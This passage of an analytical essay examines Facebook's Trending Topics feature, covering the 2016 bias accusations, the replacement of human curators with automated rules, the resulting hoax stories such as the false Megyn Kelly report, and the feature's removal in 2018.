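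A story from a left-wing blog would have met the same obstacle. The rules would have hurt conservatives more only if a larger share of their popular stories began outside established outlets. The rules explain some of the alleged omissions less well, such as that of Scott Walker. He was a sitting governor, and one early post from a news organisation or a verified page was enough to satisfy the 12-post rule.

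If conservative topics did fare worse, Facebook's records could help separate the effects of these rules from deliberate suppression.

| Comparison | If the outlet rules were responsible | If curators' politics were responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative and liberal topics with equal news coverage when reviewed | Similar rejection rates | More rejections of conservative topics |
| Rejected topics after established outlets cover them | Approval at the next review | Repeated rejection by some curators |
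| Different curators reviewing similar topics | A similar gap for all of them | A larger gap for some of them |
| Decisions before and after July 2015 | A smaller gap afterwards | Little change |

Besides the list of removed and injected stories that Thune requested, these comparisons would require the time of each decision, the curator who made it and the news coverage available at that moment. Facebook's software for *In the Story* routinely recorded some of this. Curators had to select a reason for rejecting a post and could see which colleagues had made earlier decisions about it.

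The evidence Facebook did release fits neither explanation perfectly. The nearly identical approval rates are evidence against a large effect from either the outlet rules or prejudice, at least for the period they covered. Stretch also said that most of the disputed subjects had trended on dates and at intervals consistent with how much people were discussing them. The one clear pattern in the data, more frequent boosts for topics popular across the political spectrum, is what the ten-site check would tend to produce. But one of Gizmodo's witnesses said the results depended on who was working. A rule that everyone applied in the same way would not explain that, though differences in news judgment might, even without any political motive.

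On 23 May, Stretch announced that Facebook would stop using the ten-site list, Media 1K and the list of news feeds that helped supply the queue. Curators could also no longer assign importance levels by checking the ten sites. These changes removed a likely source of unintended slant, but also the outside judgments curators had relied on. Stretch promised refresher training and closer supervision, but announced no new standard for deciding what was newsworthy. Before the changes, Facebook had mostly adopted newsrooms' conclusions, including any slant in them, whereas Gillespie had wanted it to develop editorial practices like theirs.

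### Trends, news and personalisation

Newsroom standards make sense for Trending Topics only if the list was a form of news, and Gillespie was not sure it was. In his 18 May essay, he said that news involves attention to events in the world and some judgment of their importance. Trends measure activity, showing that many people are talking about something for whatever reason. The two overlap because people often discuss public events, and Facebook treated a surge of discussion as a rough sign of importance. Gillespie thought Facebook went further when it injected stories that were not surging, creating a "simulation" of the news.

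A curator who is measuring discussion should include a popular story even if it is trivial, and has no reason to add an important story that few people are discussing. A curator who is editing a news list may leave out the trivial story and add the important one. Dropping a popular conservative story is objectionable in either case. It may leave readers of a news list less informed, and in a measure of discussion it misrepresents what people are talking about, much as a pollster would by discarding some of the answers.

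Gillespie argued that because the list depended partly on the Pages each user had liked, it neither measured what people were discussing across the site nor gave everyone the same judgment of what was important. He took this as proof that Facebook's real interest was in keeping people on the site. That conclusion is too quick, because a news service can also adapt its selection to different readers, and Facebook's importance levels made major stories more likely to reach everyone. The list is better described as a mixture of measurement, news judgment and guesses about what each user would like.

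This mixture made complaints of bias hard to check from outside. A user who could not find a story had no way to tell whether a curator had removed it or the software had ranked it too low for that user.

Personalisation also helps explain why Facebook wanted so many topics. Helberger and Trilling report that its US editors had to approve at least 60 a day, and preferably 80, because with fewer the personalised ranking would not work and everyone would see the same items. Newspaper editors can spend a meeting arguing over a few front-page stories, but Facebook's curators had to approve enough topics for its software to choose among them for each user, so some of the pressure on curators came from the design of the product.

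In January 2017, Facebook stopped personalising Trending Topics and began showing everyone in the same region the same list. According to The Verge's *Facebook ends its effort to personalize Trending Topics*, the company wanted to make sure that people didn't miss "important topics being discussed on Facebook". That aim still combined a judgment of importance with a measure of discussion, and it didn't settle what to do when a topic met only one of these criteria.

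## What happened when Facebook replaced the curators with automation

Facebook kept its curators for three months after its letter to Senator Thune. On Friday, 26 August 2016, it laid off the whole team and automated more of the work. In *Search FYI*, the notice announcing the change, Facebook said that Trending would "no longer require people to write descriptions". Users would see a short name, such as "NASA" or "#PhelpsFace", and the number of people discussing it, instead of a headline and summary. Hovering over the name or clicking on it would bring up a news article chosen by software, with an excerpt.

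People still reviewed the topics, so Facebook automated less of the process than much of the coverage suggested. Facebook wrote that its team would confirm that each topic was about a current news event.

### Who left and who stayed

Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* reported that Facebook had dismissed 15 to 18 people, all contractors who had worked there for less than a year and a half. They found out at 4 p.m. and had to leave the building by 5. Their severance was pay up to 1 September plus two weeks. Quartz later raised the number to 26 (19 curators and seven copy editors), according to an Atlantic article quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*. The first count may have left out the copy editors.

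Engineers took over the reviewing. A Facebook spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the new team would emphasise "operations and technical skill sets" (*Facebook Eliminates Human Trending Topic Editors And Replaces Them With An Algorithm*). It is unclear how many people were on the team. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Trending News Is A Total Mess* noted that about six engineers had written and updated the algorithm earlier that year.

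According to Quartz, Facebook maintained that algorithms had always selected the topics and that the editorial staff had only written descriptions. That claim is hard to reconcile with Osofsky's statement in May that curators rejected about 40% of the queue. It also conflicts with Facebook's notice, which listed "fewer individual decisions about topics" as a benefit of the change.

### Facebook's reasons

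One reason was that Facebook wanted to offer Trending to as many people as possible, which would be hard if somebody had to summarise every topic by hand. It wrote that it had always hoped to automate the process and was doing so sooner because of that year's feedback. The argument about scale is reasonable, since a team of 26 in each of fifty countries would be 1,300 people, who would need to write in many languages and know the news in each place.

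The other reason was the accusation of bias. Facebook repeated that it had found no evidence of systematic bias, but still presented the reduction in individual decisions as an improvement. This argument has some merit too. A former curator quoted in Digiday's *Best of the week* said that 90% of the team identified as liberal, including the copy editors, who had the final say on topics. Stories from outlets such as Breitbart needed more backing from other sources if a liberal reviewer found them less credible. The 90% figure is one person's estimate, and a liberal team can treat conservative stories fairly. But Facebook had struggled to show that its team did, and reviewers have less opportunity to act on their politics when they make fewer decisions.

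Having reviewers make fewer decisions would not remove any bias already in the software. Quartz thought it very likely that the algorithm had learned the curators' biases, because Gizmodo had reported that Facebook hired them mainly to train it. If so, some of their preferences could have remained in the software after Facebook replaced them, though Quartz had no direct evidence of this.

The software also reflected deliberate choices. Lichterman (2016), writing for Nieman Lab, described a Facebook patent from July 2016 in which a topic scores higher the more mentions it gets in a short time. Facebook may not have used exactly that method, but it said it gave less weight to people who posted very often. This would stop a few very active users from dominating the list, but it would also make the list a less direct count of what people were posting.

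### The new rule for accepting topics

The updated guidelines, which Lichterman quotes, made the engineers "responsible for accepting all algorithmically detected topics that reflect real-world events". According to The Washington Post's *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, they had to accept a topic if it had three recent articles from any source, or one recent article and five related posts.

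| Decision | Curators, before the change | Engineers, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a news event? | Look for it in Google News and other sources | Count recent articles and posts |
| Is the story true? | Verify it independently | No check before accepting the topic |
| Which article do users see? | Reject the software's choice if it is biased, clickbait or irrelevant | Leave the choice to the software |
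| What text do users see? | A headline and summary written by a curator | A short name, with an excerpt on hovering |

The August rule required three articles but set no condition on who published them. Curators had also needed three sources, but those had to come from the Media 1K list, which Facebook stopped using after Thune's inquiry.

Someone still had to set the minimum at three articles, decide that an unknown site counted as much as a newspaper, and choose how old an article could be. Gillespie includes several questions like these in his list of human decisions. Curators had answered them topic by topic, but Facebook now set one threshold for every topic.

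The new threshold did not favor established outlets, which removed a possible obstacle to conservative stories. But the old preference would also have stopped many stories that those outlets had ignored for being false. An engineer who only counted articles could not tell these from stories the outlets had neglected.

### The false story about Megyn Kelly

On Sunday, 28 August, two days after the dismissals, the Fox News presenter Megyn Kelly's name appeared in Trending. Users who hovered over it saw an article claiming that Fox had fired her for supporting Hillary Clinton, the Democratic candidate for president. Fox had not fired her. The article came from EndingTheFed.com, which often republished false stories, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Made This Sketchy Website's Fake Story A Top Trending Topic*. The site's five most popular articles had received more than 1.2 million likes,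 shares and comments since May.

The Washington Post's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News* (2016) found three sites using the same headline for the story. One of them, Conservative 101, based its three paragraphs of speculation on a single news source, a Vanity Fair article. Three copies of one rumor, or one copy with five posts about it, would have satisfied the three-article rule.

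Osofsky said that the review team had accepted the story about Kelly "thinking it was a real-world topic". The Washington Times (2016) printed his statement but also wrote that the story had gone through automatically, which the statement contradicts. According to The Ringer's *Sometimes, the bots can’t fix it* (2016), the reviewers had checked that posts about Kelly existed, but not that they were true. The topic came up for a second review on Monday morning because its sources were probably inaccurate. Facebook then decided it was a hoax, removed it and apologised.

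A strict reading of the guidelines would have led reviewers to check whether Kelly still had her job, because a firing that never happened is not a real-world event. But the guidelines also let them settle the question by counting articles. Facebook's usual example, #lunch, didn't help them with false stories, because it illustrates a topic with no story behind it. The reviewers seem to have done what Facebook asked, and the company itself said that the topic had "met the conditions for acceptance at the time".

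Facebook users had already shared the hoax article widely before Trending amplified it. The hoax continued after Facebook removed the topic. Poynter (2016) reported that Conservative 101 posted a story with an almost identical headline on 10 September, and that the story drew 13,000 reactions.

#McChicken also trended around this time because of a video of a man using the McDonald's sandwich in a sex act. Associated Press' *Facebook changes to Trending Topics questioned after blunder* (2016) reports Facebook's position that the topic didn't violate its content policy and that any trending topic reflecting a real event could appear. Unlike the Kelly story, this one was true. It is embarrassing on a news list, but a list that measures what people are discussing ought to include it.

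### The Washington Post's audit

The Washington Post logged every news story that trended on four Facebook accounts during the 17 workdays from 31 August to 22 September. It found five stories that were "indisputably fake" and three that were "profoundly inaccurate". Press releases, blog posts and links to online stores also trended regularly.

Some of these stories were themselves false, like the Kelly story. In one, a Clemson University administrator had thrown a praying man off campus, an account the university refuted. In other cases, people were discussing something real, but the software attached a bad article to it. On 8 September, the day after Apple announced a new iPhone, Facebook promoted a satirical site's article about the phone's magical features. The next day, shortly before the anniversary of the September 11 attacks, it promoted a tabloid story that described them as a "controlled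 demolition".

Requiring more articles would have done little about the iPhone story, because there were plenty of genuine articles about the phone. Somebody had to look at the article the software had picked. Curators had been able to reject its choice, but the new team did not check links.

The Post warned that its results were not conclusive. Facebook personalised the list and the reporters watched it only during working hours, so they may have missed some hoaxes. Their article does not give the total number of stories they logged, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the eight.

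The lack of a comparable count from before 26 August is a more serious limitation. The audit shows that false stories got through after the change, but not that more got through than before. Even with an earlier count, the comparison would have needed care, because the audit took place during the last months of a presidential campaign, when political hoaxes may have been more common anyway.

Adam Schrader, who worked on the team for four months until August 2016, told Digiday in *‘A petri dish of bullshit’* that before the change, false stories surfaced "almost daily" for curators to review, and that curators suppressed the ones they found. One was a video of an eagle snatching a child. A second former curator, who worked there in 2015, also remembered this as routine. Both had a reason to defend the team's work, and neither could say how many false stories the team had missed.

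Their account fits what the Post saw in Signal, a Facebook product that showed popular topics before and after approval. The unapproved list was a jumble of "place names, sports teams and conspiracies". Most likely, false stories had been in the queue all along, and Facebook had removed much of the checking that used to stop them.

Facebook gave the Post no sign that it would change the review rules. Adam Mosseri, a vice-president of product management, said at a conference that the company was working on automated filters for hoaxes and parody.

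### The changes of 2017 and the end of Trending

In January 2017, Facebook revised the software to consider how many publishers were posting articles about a topic and the engagement with those articles as a group. Previously, heavy engagement with a single post or article could make a topic trend. Facebook said the change would help ensure that the topics were real events "covered by multiple news outlets" and might also keep out hoaxes. The software also used signals from the news feed, such as users' reports that a story was fake.

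By counting publishers, Facebook restored a crude version of the curators' check for other coverage. The method works only if the publishers report independently rather than copy the same rumor. Facebook's notice did not explain how the software would deal with copies. The Post's audit had ended four months earlier, so it cannot show whether the new method worked better.

Headlines also returned, which Facebook said users had requested more than any other addition since August. Software chose a publisher's headline for each topic, based on engagement with the article and the publisher, and on links from other articles. Users could again read a description written by a person, but that person now worked for a publisher, and popularity helped determine which publisher's version users saw.

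By April 2017 the changes had reached all five countries that had Trending: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and India. On 1 June 2018, Facebook announced that it would remove the feature the following week. Hardiman (2018), in *Removing Trending From Facebook*, wrote that Trending had been available in only five countries and had accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers on average, and that people had found it "less and less useful". Facebook had automated the list partly to offer it to more of the world, but nearly two years later it had not expanded beyond those five countries.

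In 2016, a former curator interviewed by Digiday predicted that Facebook would drop Trending once users noticed the decline in quality. Hardiman's announcement fits that prediction but does not confirm it. She gave no usage figures from before and after the curators left, and she said people were increasingly reading news on phones, where users had to tap the search bar to find Trending. CJR's *Facebook kills its Trending Topics feature* (2018) doubted that lack of interest was the only reason for dropping it, given how much controversy the feature had caused.

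One possible replacement was a "breaking news" label that 80 publishers were testing on their own posts. Hardiman also wrote that Facebook wanted the news on its site to come from "trustworthy and quality sources". Somebody would have to decide which sources qualified, a decision Facebook had avoided with its August 2016 rule by accepting articles from anyone.

### What Gillespie wrote afterwards

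Gillespie's two essays on Trending Topics appeared three months before Facebook dismissed the curators, and he does not seem to have published anything about the dismissals or the automation. *Custodians of the Internet* (Gillespie, 2018), his book about how platforms moderate what their users post, has no index entry for Trending Topics. He also did not mention Trending Topics when he introduced the book on the Social Media Collective blog, days after Facebook announced the feature's removal.

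The book discusses similar cases. In 2009 an Amazon employee mistakenly marked more than 57,000 gay- and lesbian-themed books as "adult", and the company's system automatically dropped them from its sales rankings. A badly chosen threshold at Facebook would likewise affect every topic. Gillespie concluded from the Amazon case that measures that look purely quantitative can be "infused with value judgments about propriety".

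He also describes Facebook's removal, in September 2016, of a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Much of the press treated the decision as thoughtless or even automatic. Gillespie thought a paid reviewer had almost certainly made it under Facebook's policy on that specific image. People also made the Megyn Kelly mistake by following a rule.

His later work is more relevant to Facebook's argument from scale. In the magazine Logic in 2018, he accepted that scale was a real difficulty, writing that very large platforms are "qualitatively more complex" than they were when small. But in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), he argued that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should". That article is about policing content that breaks a platform's rules, not selecting news. *AI red-teaming is a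 sociotechnical problem* (2024), which he wrote with colleagues, is about generative AI and covers the values and work involved in red-teaming, or testing AI systems by trying to make them produce harmful output.

His view of the August change therefore has to be inferred from his May essays. In the first, on the Social Media Collective blog, he warned that an unmanaged trending list could become "a playground for trolls", or reveal how little people used Facebook to discuss public affairs. This warning fits #McChicken better than the Kelly story, because he did not mention false news reports among the dangers.

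In the second Social Media Collective essay, Gillespie complained that Facebook had treated the list as "an information processing problem, not an editorial one". By that reasoning, replacing a curator's checks with a count of articles would repeat the mistake. He also suspected that what the curators learned about trending topics never reached the people who designed the algorithms. A former member of the team later told the Post that the fake stories were "beyond predictable" to anyone who had worked with the product itself, "not just the code".
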